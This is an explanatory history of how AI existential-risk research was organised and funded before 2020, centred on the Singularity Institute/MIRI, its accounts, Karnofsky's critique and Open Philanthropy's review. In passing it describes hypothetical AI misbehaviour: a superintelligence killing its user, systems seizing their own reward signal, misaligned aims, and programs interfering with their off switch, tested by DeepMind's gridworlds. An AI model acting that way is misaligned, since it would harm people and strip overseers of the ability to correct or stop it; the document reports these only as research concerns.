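# Funding and institutions for existential-risk research on advanced AI before 2020

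## Who worked on catastrophic AI risk before 2020, and how they were paid

Between 2000 and 2019 a small set of charities, university centres and companies studied whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and how to prevent one. The field began with one US charity, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and grew slowly. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) lists seven organisations working on global catastrophes of every kind, with combined budgets of a few million dollars a year. The two biggest, the former Singularity Institute and an institute at Oxford, each ran on about $1.1 million. According to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*, Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to one new centre in 2019. That was more per year than the combined budgets of the seven organisations listed in 2014.

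Open Philanthropy is a US grantmaker that began as GiveWell Labs, inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. It has since become Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note on Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*.

### Terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is terminal for all of humanity. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines the term more fully as a threat either to end Earth's intelligent life too early or to drastically and permanently destroy its potential for desirable development. Humanity could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe, for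 instance if civilisation collapsed and never recovered, or if it reached its technological peak in a dismal form that nobody could repair.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider and vaguer class that includes worldwide disasters humanity would survive. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković edited a 2008 book on these risks, and Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives their rough threshold as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Open Philanthropy set a higher threshold, counting only risks that could worsen humanity's very long-term course. An influenza pandemic that killed ten million people would meet the first threshold but quite possibly not the second. Groups that work on global catastrophic risk also study nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, so only part of their money belongs in a total for AI.

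"AI safety" can mean any effort to make AI systems reliable, such as keeping a self-driving car on the road. The narrower sense, which is the relevant one for tracing this funding, is work explicitly intended to reduce existential or catastrophic risk from advanced AI. AI strategy and governance is research on how states, firms and institutions should handle the technology. The political scientist Allan Dafoe distinguished safety from governance in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda he wrote at Oxford. For him, safety concerns the technical question of how people build AI, and governance concerns the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it.

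The oldest worry was about a machine's goals. In 2002 Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. Beard and Torres quote the passage in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), and trace its ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute. By 2018 Dafoe had a longer list of dangers: totalitarian rule that AI surveillance makes hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims do not match human values, and a slow loss of what people care about as competition forces them to trade it for power. He thought a race between companies or countries would make systems with mismatched aims more likely, because safety measures probably take time and resources. He also cautioned that studying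 extreme risks does not imply that they are probable.

### The bodies that did the work

Independent charities had the most freedom. The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, could choose its own questions and hire whomever it liked without having to persuade a faculty. But it lacked academic standing, so outsiders didn't have the usual ways to tell whether its research was good. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they had trouble judging the technical quality of the research. US charities must file a yearly financial return, Form 990, which anyone can read, so their income and spending are comparatively easy to trace.

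University centres, by contrast, had prestige but less control, above all over hiring. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge both had the name of a famous university. Seth Baum, who ran a small risk institute, told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that the Cambridge founders were using the university's brand to bring important people together. Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that outside faculty members sat on appointment panels and that there was strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise as academic. He also describes a freeze on hiring and fundraising that Oxford's philosophy faculty imposed from 2020, though he says his account is not unbiased.

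The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, was mainly an advocacy and grant-making group. It organised conferences, published an open letter, and in 2015 distributed money from the entrepreneur Elon Musk through a grant competition. Such a group can fund established academics who would never leave their posts for a small charity, but it has little control over the research after awarding the money, and it depends on a wealthy donor. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another charity, made grants and also used money from Open Philanthropy to provide contract workers for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, presumably because a charity can hire faster than a university.

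Safety researchers at companies worked closest to the technology. Those at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and at OpenAI in San Francisco had engineers and computing power and could test ideas on working systems. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, for example, presents a set of small environments that test for properties such as whether a program will interfere with its own off switch. But these researchers' employers were also building the technology that worried them, and management could move people or change priorities at will. Outsiders usually couldn't tell from a company's accounts how much it spent on safety.

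### The money and its conditions

Small donors attached no conditions to their gifts, but they also made no commitment to give again. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser did unusually well in a year when cryptocurrency prices soared and some holders donated part of their gains. Its later fundraisers raised less, and *Timeline of AI safety* cites MIRI's suggestion that cryptocurrency prices were one reason.

A large private gift could quickly change an organisation's size. Musk gave $10 million for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, and in December 2017 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave about $5 million to the Berkeley initiative's grants programme. Such gifts usually involve less paperwork than an academic application, but they depend on one person's continued interest. The investor Peter Thiel was a main supporter of the early field and appears to have stopped giving after 2015.

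Academic grants were steadier, but they diverted researchers from their own priorities. FHI's first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI, told Open Philanthropy in 2013 that the institute won such grants reliably enough to stay in existence, but that they often required it to shift its work towards the funder's interests, and that constantly applying for them took up staff time. Shulman and Sandberg both speak as applicants, and a public funder could fairly answer that it has no duty to pay for an agenda it did not choose.

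Some foundation grants were for a stated purpose, and others were general support, which the recipient could spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes a grant of the first kind, $2.4 million over four years to an academic laboratory for technical research on risks from advanced AI. Nearly every small organisation wants general support, but at a large one it makes spending on any one purpose harder to trace. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years to a laboratory whose main business was building AI, so how much of that $30 million counts as safety spending is a matter of judgement.

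Even when giving general support, Open Philanthropy usually avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the recipient would not collapse if one funder left. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that this meant raising as much again from others. An organisation could also draw on several kinds of funding at once. GovAI (2018), the Oxford group that Dafoe ran, thanked Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust (a British research funder) and the Future of Life Institute.

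Being paid from a company's budget was the simplest arrangement for researchers, who drew a salary and wrote no grant applications, but it depended on the company continuing to want the work.

### Effective altruism

Much of the later money came from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Its members compare causes that ordinary charity usually treats separately, and one of their tests is neglectedness, since an extra dollar may achieve more on a problem that receives few resources. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, named four focus areas for the movement: poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future (which included AI safety), and the growth of effective altruism itself. Beard and Torres connect the movement's growth after 2009 with a significant increase in interest in existential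 risk and support for its study. They say the earlier researchers came largely out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The two groups overlapped, and Beard and Torres note that many scholars moved between them without strongly changing their minds. In 2017 the movement also set up pooled funds, including a Long-Term Future Fund, so that small donors could let someone else choose the recipients.

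### How to count a grant

Effective altruists took from GiveWell the habit of asking about "room for more funding", meaning how much more money an organisation could use productively. GiveWell asks what the next donation would make happen that would not have happened otherwise. Its standard example is Smile Train, a surgery charity that by GiveWell's analysis had enough money but too few surgeons. In AI research, FHI had a similar problem. Open Philanthropy awarded it £13.3 million in 2018, but Sandberg reports that much of the money stayed unspent because the philosophy faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later stopped it.

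GiveWell also doubts that a donor can avoid the question by earmarking a gift for one programme. A charity that receives $10,000 for programme A can move $10,000 of its unrestricted money from A to B, so the donor has in effect paid for B. This applies mostly to small donors, because a large foundation can offer enough money at once to make a project happen that otherwise would not.

FHI's unspent millions also show how awards differ from spending. An award is the sum a funder promises, often over several years, while spending is what the recipient uses in a given year. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million for use over three years, from 2018 to 2020. A count of awards puts the full $3.75 million in 2017, while a count of spending puts $1.25 million in each of the next three years. If both counts stop at the end of 2019, the totals are $3.75 million and $2.5 million.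 Renewals complicate this further because grants can overlap, as they did when Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019.

Regranting, where one organisation passes donated money on to another, causes a different error, double counting. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 over two years through MIRI to AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting. Adding MIRI's income to AI Impacts' income counts that $100,000 twice. The same error occurs on a larger scale with the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, from which FHI researchers received $1.8 million.

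### When the organisations started

| Year | Organisation | Kind of body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | Independent charity |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | University centre |
| 2010 | DeepMind | Company |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Independent charity |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | University centre |
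| 2013 | Foundational Research Institute | Independent charity |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute | Advocacy and grant-making group |
| 2014 | AI Impacts | Research project, with money through MIRI |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Nonprofit laboratory, with a company arm from 2019 |
| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | University centre |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | University centre |
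| 2017 | Long-Term Future Fund | Pooled fund for donors |
| 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Charity for grants and research support |
| 2017 | Governance of AI Program, Oxford | Programme within FHI |
| 2018 | Ought | Independent charity |
| 2018 | Median Group | Independent charity |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | University centre |
| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant-making group |

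The Oxford and Cambridge dates come from Sandberg, writing for FHI. The others come from *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary compilation, and are less reliable. Sandberg dates the start of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2012, while the *Timeline* dates it to July 2013. They probably differ on what counts as a start, since in September 2013 the centre had a board and one employee, whom it shared with FHI, and was still applying for grants to hire researchers. The Leverhulme Centre's start is also dated differently, to either 2016 or December 2015.

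The Singularity Institute's founding date matters most because the whole history starts from it. Beard and Torres give 2005, which must be a mistake. The *Timeline* gives 27 July 2000, and dates the mission stated on the charity's Form 990, to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to the same year.

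## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. He had spent two years writing plans for a machine more intelligent than any human, and they set up the charity to build one. When it gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity", meaning the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. The institute would do this by designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that understands and keeps improving its own code.

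From the start, the founders wanted this machine to be Friendly, with goals compatible with human values, but their view of the danger changed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology, dates Yudkowsky's "naturalistic awakening" to between 2000 and 2003. He realised then that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. If a sufficiently intelligent machine works out for itself what is good, building it sooner is better. But if it doesn't, a team that makes the machine intelligent without getting its goals right will cause a catastrophe.

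The institute's official purpose shifted in the same direction, though more slowly. Until 2006 it was to create a Friendly AI. In 2007 the institute changed it to developing AI that stays safe and stable while modifying itself, and in 2010 it added building up a research community and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. The institute still hoped to build a Friendly AI. In February 2011 staff told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, that their mission was to make sure a Friendly AI came before an unfriendly one. They said that they were still laying the groundwork and that with the right team the project could cost several million dollars a year, compared with the roughly $500,000 the institute was then spending.

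### The projects

The first major publication was the essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which described the design features and mental architecture that a benevolent AI would need. It also analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and how far the designers' decisions could shape those differences. While AI as a field aimed to understand intelligence and create a mind, Yudkowsky asked whether creating that mind would benefit the world, and he treated this as a design problem to solve in advance. The institute published guidelines on Friendly AI the same week.

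In July 2001 the institute also began developing Flare, a programming language intended to help build a superhuman AI. Dmitriy Myshkin led the project, which the institute cancelled in 2003. Staff later told Karnofsky that Flare could have succeeded, but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem. They said the institute had so few impressive results after ten years because it had changed course a lot, and gave Flare as an example.

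By April 2003 Yudkowsky was telling the institute's followers that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talented people. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004. In 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area to be closer to the technology industry and its money, and from then on it put much of its effort into finding people.

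The most visible result was the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute founded with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first was held at Stanford in May 2006, and it became an annual event with talks on AI and other emerging technologies. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. In 2008 the institute began charging for admission, which had been free, and accepting sponsors. In its 2011 strategic plan, the institute reported that the Summit was beginning to make a profit while reaching more people.

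Yudkowsky also recruited through his writing. He wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think clearly, first on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* and then on LessWrong, a forum that he started in February 2009. Most of the essays are about reasoning in general rather than AI. In its 2011 plan, the institute treated the forum as a way to find supporters. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a Harry Potter fan fiction novel with a rationalist hero, and later surveys found that at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through the novel.

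Many LessWrong readers joined the Visiting Fellows programme, which started in 2009 and brought people to live and work with the staff for weeks or months. By early 2011 it cost about $15,000 a month, though staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations. All participants got room and board, and three also got $1,500 a month. They worked on modelling friendliness and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations. Papers and talks by people at the institute in 2009 included Carl Shulman's *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*. The programme ended in March 2011, and a "Rationality Bootcamp" replaced it that summer. The institute then moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which it announced in spring 2012.

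In 2007 Ben Goertzel, who designed general AI systems, became the institute's director of research. In 2008 the institute supported the launch of OpenCog, an AI project he directed that fits awkwardly with the institute's other projects. OpenCog remained central to his research there until 2010. By 2012 Yudkowsky was listing Goertzel among the people who had written that pursuing Friendly AI was silly.

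### The accounts

An outsider on LessWrong who was deciding whether to donate reviewed the institute's Form 990 returns for 2002 to 2009 in *SIAI* (2011), titled after the institute's initials. The charity had only about $32,450 at the end of 2004. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky in research grants instead of a salary and, because he was also an officer, stated that none of this money came from public funds. The 2005 accounts mistakenly imply a closing balance of $165,284, but the 2006 accounts open with $95,105. The outsider traced the gap to roughly $72,000 of programme costs that the charity seems not to have fully deducted, and concluded that no money was missing.

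The institute began receiving larger sums when Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became involved. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he led a challenge that matched donations up to $100,000, and he joined the board of advisors before it closed. Donations and officers' pay, which the charity now reported as salaries, both rose sharply in 2006. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. In 2008 the institute ran its only deficit between 2002 and 2009, apparently covering it with part of the previous year's surplus. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20% that year, although total pay for officers fell steadily after 2006.

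The institute's gross receipts in 2009 were $631,794. In November an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that someone had stolen $118,803. That was 22% of the year's budget, which Karnofsky (2012) gives as $541,080. Judging by its 2010 return, the charity had only about $170,000 left when that year began. The charity made Willey its chief compliance officer and later its chief operating officer. According to the institute, two former employees took the money, and in 2012 it won judgments requiring them to repay all of it, but by that July it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

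For 2010 onwards, ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has the totals from the returns:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Programme income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Total income, with interest | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Spending | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
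| Net assets at year end | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |

Almost all programme income probably came from the Summit, which had been its only source up to 2009. The 2012 asset sales presumably include the Summit, which the institute sold that December.

In February 2011, staff told Karnofsky that expenses were about $500,000 a year and that income over the past year was $500,000 to $700,000. These figures look too low beside this table, but staff may have left out the Summit, which they said slightly more than covered its costs. Subtracting 2010's programme income from that year's spending leaves about $486,000, which is consistent with that. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. These salaries and the Fellows programme account for about $400,000 of the $500,000.

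About $250,000 of the past year's income came from Thiel, which would be a third of the donations on the 2010 return if the two cover the same period. His gifts mentioned here total at most $475,000, but MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among donors of at least $500,000, so he gave more in total. The list also includes Jaan Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans, who together matched up to $125,000 of donations in the winter of 2010–11. The outsider on LessWrong had wrongly expected a broad base of small donors and a conference that lost money. The outsider decided to donate but warned that the charity relied heavily on a few people and had less than a year's spending in reserve.

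### Karnofsky's critique

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them, but that he did not see the institute as a strong opportunity for donors. When he asked in 2011 whether more money would let the institute do more, its staff had no immediate plans for extra funding. In May 2012 he explained his reservations about the institute at length on LessWrong, where its supporters would read them.

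Karnofsky first argued that any "Friendly" agent would be dangerous. Even if the institute built a superintelligent AI with a formal argument that its goals were safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where proofs of security often turn out to contain a mistake or rest on a faulty definition of security, even after decades of practice. A proof of Friendliness could fail in the same ways. The designers might also correctly specify values that turn out to be catastrophic, or the AI might have a flawed model of the world that nobody notices until it has already made large changes. Complex plans usually fail without feedback, he argued, and this one would risk the world on a theory that nobody had tested by experiment.

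Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the best one, leaving the user to decide whether to take it. In his account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximize some measure, given the available data. The tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, as they can in most software, they can leave out the action and keep most of the benefit. A tool would have no wants, and so no motive to deceive anyone. It could also help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make earlier theories of Friendliness obsolete.

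He anticipated the objection that an AI which improves itself must become an agent, and answered that programmers could run the process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. He also argued that a tool that needed more data could report this and explain why, without collecting the data itself. If people built agents anyway to gain power over rivals, they would be ignoring ordinary caution, so he didn't expect them to slow down for a theory of Friendliness either. He thought that risk called for security measures to stop them.

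Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario was too specific, because it required a sudden jump to a machine far better than people at everything. Specialised programs were already overtaking people in one area after another, and he thought they might change the world so much before general AI arrived that theories from 2012 would no longer apply. He had earlier compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He also suggested that Friendliness might not be a separate problem, since programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was. He put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant at over 90%. He concluded that the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, and that if it did, it would increase that risk.

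Much of the post was about the organisation itself, because he thought competence mattered a great deal for a charity with no track record on its main task. The institute had written an enormous amount without clearly answering his basic objections. It had few impressive endorsements, and its most often named supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, didn't seem to him to share its views. It had avoided tests of its ability, such as inventing something commercially useful. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no good evidence for this. It spent most of its time on things other than AI or Friendliness theory, and published little for its size. He also considered the theft a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and had seen no satisfactory public explanation of it.

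He advised donors concerned about existential risk to put their money in a fund for future use, and thought that withholding it would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success was enough to justify donating. But he liked the sincerity of the institute's people and had a good impression of its new leaders, so he expected the situation to change.

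### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, read a draft before Karnofsky posted it. He agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but ones the institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He put the tool argument in the second group. Karnofsky quoted his response at the top of the post and counted it in the institute's favour.

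In his full reply that July, Muehlhauser conceded most of the organisational complaints. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it lacked impressive endorsements and had not tried very hard to get them, although a leading AI textbook now discussed its ideas. He thought its people were more rational than most, but that they, himself included, had often overestimated themselves, and that its leaders had at times been quite irrational about running an organisation. He said Karnofsky was right to be concerned about the theft, and that at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the accounts.

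He did not concede that the institute had spent its time on the wrong things. He argued that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough brilliant mathematicians who cared about the problem. Until recently the institute had lacked both, and it used the Summit, LessWrong and the novel to find them. This is a reasonable defence of the order in which it did things, and the donors who arrived through the novel support it. But it also means that for most of its first twelve years the institute did rather little of the research it existed to do. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) reports more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined, counting some whose publication had slipped to 2013. That reflects well on Muehlhauser's first full year, but it also supports Karnofsky's complaint about the earlier ones.

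Muehlhauser rejected two other points because he thought that commercial inventions would mostly have distracted the institute from its mission and that worldly success is only weak evidence of rationality. He also thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting again, because it already had donors, supporters and experience.

Muehlhauser agreed that making a Friendly agent safe was extremely hard, and he listed further ways to fail. But he argued that not trying would be worse, because people would then almost certainly get an unfriendly AI. That argument works only if nobody has a safer option, so he thought Karnofsky's first objection, that a Friendly agent would be dangerous, depended on the one about tools.

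Yudkowsky answered the objection about tool AI himself. He argued that a tool and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside. Both would need a predictive model of the world, for example, and somebody would have to make sure that the machine could correctly identify its human user within that model. The important skill was foreseeing from a mathematical design what an AI would do in reality, such as try to seize control of its own reward signal. Anyone building a powerful tool would need experts with that skill just as much as anyone building an agent, because tools had hidden dangers of their own. He also didn't find it strange that the institute had never addressed the idea, since many eminent people had each thought a different solution was the obvious one. Kurzweil, for instance, wanted to merge humans with AIs.

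Muehlhauser added that people will want to build agents because agents are powerful, and that even if six careful teams stop at tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not naively claimed that building tools would be enough.

Events have supported Muehlhauser's view of incentives. Companies first sold language models mainly as programs that answer questions. They then gave the same kind of model access to code, files and the web and let it act, because customers will pay for finished work. By 2026, people were widely using AI systems as agents. Karnofsky was right that tools can be separated from agents, since one model can either suggest a change to a program or make it. He was also right that useful but limited systems would come first and that people would be able to experiment on them, so AI safety has not had to rely on a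 single untested theory. But his case for the safety of tools depended on developers stopping at tools, and they did not, though they could have. He had imagined that someone who chose an agent over a tool would be reckless and hungry for power, but ordinary commercial demand was enough to lead companies to build agents.

Muehlhauser replied to the charge that the scenario was too specific by saying that the case didn't depend on a sudden jump or on any one design. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people like, and that there is work that can improve the odds, some of which will take a long time. He described the proposed team as a standing group of experts who would keep checking which research was still likely to matter. This position was much easier to defend than the one Karnofsky had attacked, and fairly different from the founding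 plan to build a seed AI. Muehlhauser admitted that the institute's name and the time Yudkowsky had spent arguing for a sudden jump had given people the wrong idea.

By the end of 2012 the institute had given up much of what Karnofsky saw as a distraction. Vassar left that year to co-found a medical research company. In November the institute held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, the kind of mathematics it now wanted to pursue. In December it announced that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had acquired the Summit. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012) calls this sale and the separation of the Center for Applied Rationality part of a "profound transition". The institute sought $115,000 in donations to pay for research, which several major donors would match. It changed its name to MIRI on 30 January 2013.

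## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and its outside review, 2013 to 2019

The Singularity Institute changed its name as part of the sale of the Summit. People could easily confuse it with Singularity University, so it agreed to give up the word "Singularity". Staff wanted a neutral replacement because researchers had told them they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan" (MIRI, 2013). MIRI now promised "a singular focus on research".

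In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser told supporters that after years of outreach, the community was large enough for the institute to find qualified researchers if it had the money to hire them. By spring 2014 MIRI had three full-time researchers, and its donors still came mostly from the audience Yudkowsky had built. For MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser heard from about 35 people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013. Twenty-one had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's essays, and about half mentioned excitement about the new technical work. Muehlhauser found it very hard to win donors elsewhere.

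### Agent foundations

MIRI called its research programme agent foundations and released the agenda for it around the end of 2014. Textbook theories of rational choice usually describe an agent that stands outside its environment and can consider every possibility in it. A real machine is part of the world and much smaller than it, has to reason about itself, and may contain parts that work against each other. MIRI wanted to know what reliable reasoning would mean for such a machine.

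Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as director in 2015, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that the aim was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. The researchers didn't expect the answers to be a blueprint for a safe AI. Soares pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky imagines people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws.

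One of the problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. In standard probability theory, a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it assigns a probability of 1 to anything provable and 0 to anything refutable. But a sensible person asked whether some very distant digit of π is a 7 would say the chance is one in ten, until somebody computed the digit.

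MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) gives two requirements for guesses of this kind. They should respect known logical relationships. For example, if a program can't output both a 3 and a 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to no more than 1, even if nobody has time to run the program. They should also reflect patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π expects 8s and 3s to be equally common, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible.

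In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, who had joined MIRI the previous December, found a way to meet both. He called it logical induction, and it works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Prices are reasonable if no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the shares for "outputs 3" and "outputs 7" together cost more than $1, a trader could sell both and be sure of a profit. If the market kept pricing 8s too low, a trader could keep profiting by buying them. Garrabrant's algorithm simulates a growing list of such traders and sets prices that stop them from getting rich. Its probabilities often become accurate long before a proof is found.

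MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) calls this possibly the organisation's most significant technical result. The result shows that the task is possible in principle, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Soares admitted that machine learning researchers had no use for it and said that it wasn't meant to be useful to them. He was excited because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

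Other parts of the agenda went less well. MIRI graded its own progress each year, and in both 2015 and 2016 it expected "modest" progress on error tolerance but reported "limited" progress. This area includes corrigibility, the problem of designing a machine that lets its operators correct it. Error tolerance is arguably closer to what most people would want from an AI safety charity than research on assigning probabilities to digits of π.

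### Income, spending and staff

MIRI's tax returns, as compiled by ProPublica, show its spending growing almost ninefold in six years:

| | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Researchers at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,778,189 | 1 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $2,186,119 | 3 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $2,256,838 | 6 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $3,103,359 | 7 |
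| 2017 | $5,937,897 | $2,123,167 | $7,646,931 | 11 |
| 2018 | $5,708,399 | $3,660,550 | $8,905,891 | 14 |
| 2019 | $4,756,765 | $6,050,067 | $8,620,818 | 19 |

MIRI spent about $16.9 million over the seven years. The researcher counts come from its annual reviews and fundraising posts. The counts for 2013, 2017 and 2018 are approximate because they were made by counting back through the hires MIRI reported. The 2018 return lists 26 employees in all roles.

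MIRI's donors changed over this period. In the year from March 2013, Jed McCaleb, who had created the Ripple payment system, made the largest gift, $525,000 in XRP, the cryptocurrency Ripple uses. Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn $100,000. Contributions to MIRI grew by 28% in 2015 even though Thiel's support ended, helped by $166,943 from the Future of Life Institute and at least $137,023 through Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that raises money from professional poker players. In 2016 Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur who later joined MIRI's board, gave $300,000.

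In 2017 MIRI raised $5.85 million, more than two and a half times as much as the year before. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), about 42% of this was cryptocurrency. An anonymous donor gave $1.01 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave about $765,000. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and three poker players gave $295,899 in bitcoin through a matching challenge. Without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4 million, about 50% more than in 2016. It spent $2.1 million that year, so its net assets more than doubled.

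MIRI used the surplus to grow. It had expected to spend about $2.8 million in 2018, but by its own count it spent $3.75 million. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) attributes much of the difference to recruitment and a new office. MIRI held eight workshops to introduce programmers to AI risk, hosted nine interns for about $170,000, and spent about $300,000 on securing and renovating the office. Of the people who attended a workshop that year, one joined the staff full time and four became interns. MIRI also began paying salaries closer to those in the technology industry. In 2019 it paid Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, $428,513, nearly three times Yudkowsky's pay.

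### Open Philanthropy's review

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that MIRI published little for its size. By 2016 he was executive director of Open Philanthropy, and MIRI had produced enough research for him to have it thoroughly reviewed. Nick Beckstead led the investigation, and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, did much of the technical work. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy the year before, but Open Philanthropy does not list him among the people whose judgements decided the grant.

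MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour work by newer staff, since a grant would pay for more people like them. This also excluded older work that Paul Christiano, one of the reviewers, might have helped write. Four of the five were about uncertainty over mathematical statements. The fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

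Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers who worked on machine learning: Christiano at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Christopher Olah at Google Brain and Dario Amodei at OpenAI. Two of them read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth item was logical induction, which Garrabrant had not yet written up and MIRI wanted to keep confidential, so the outside academics never saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing a presentation.

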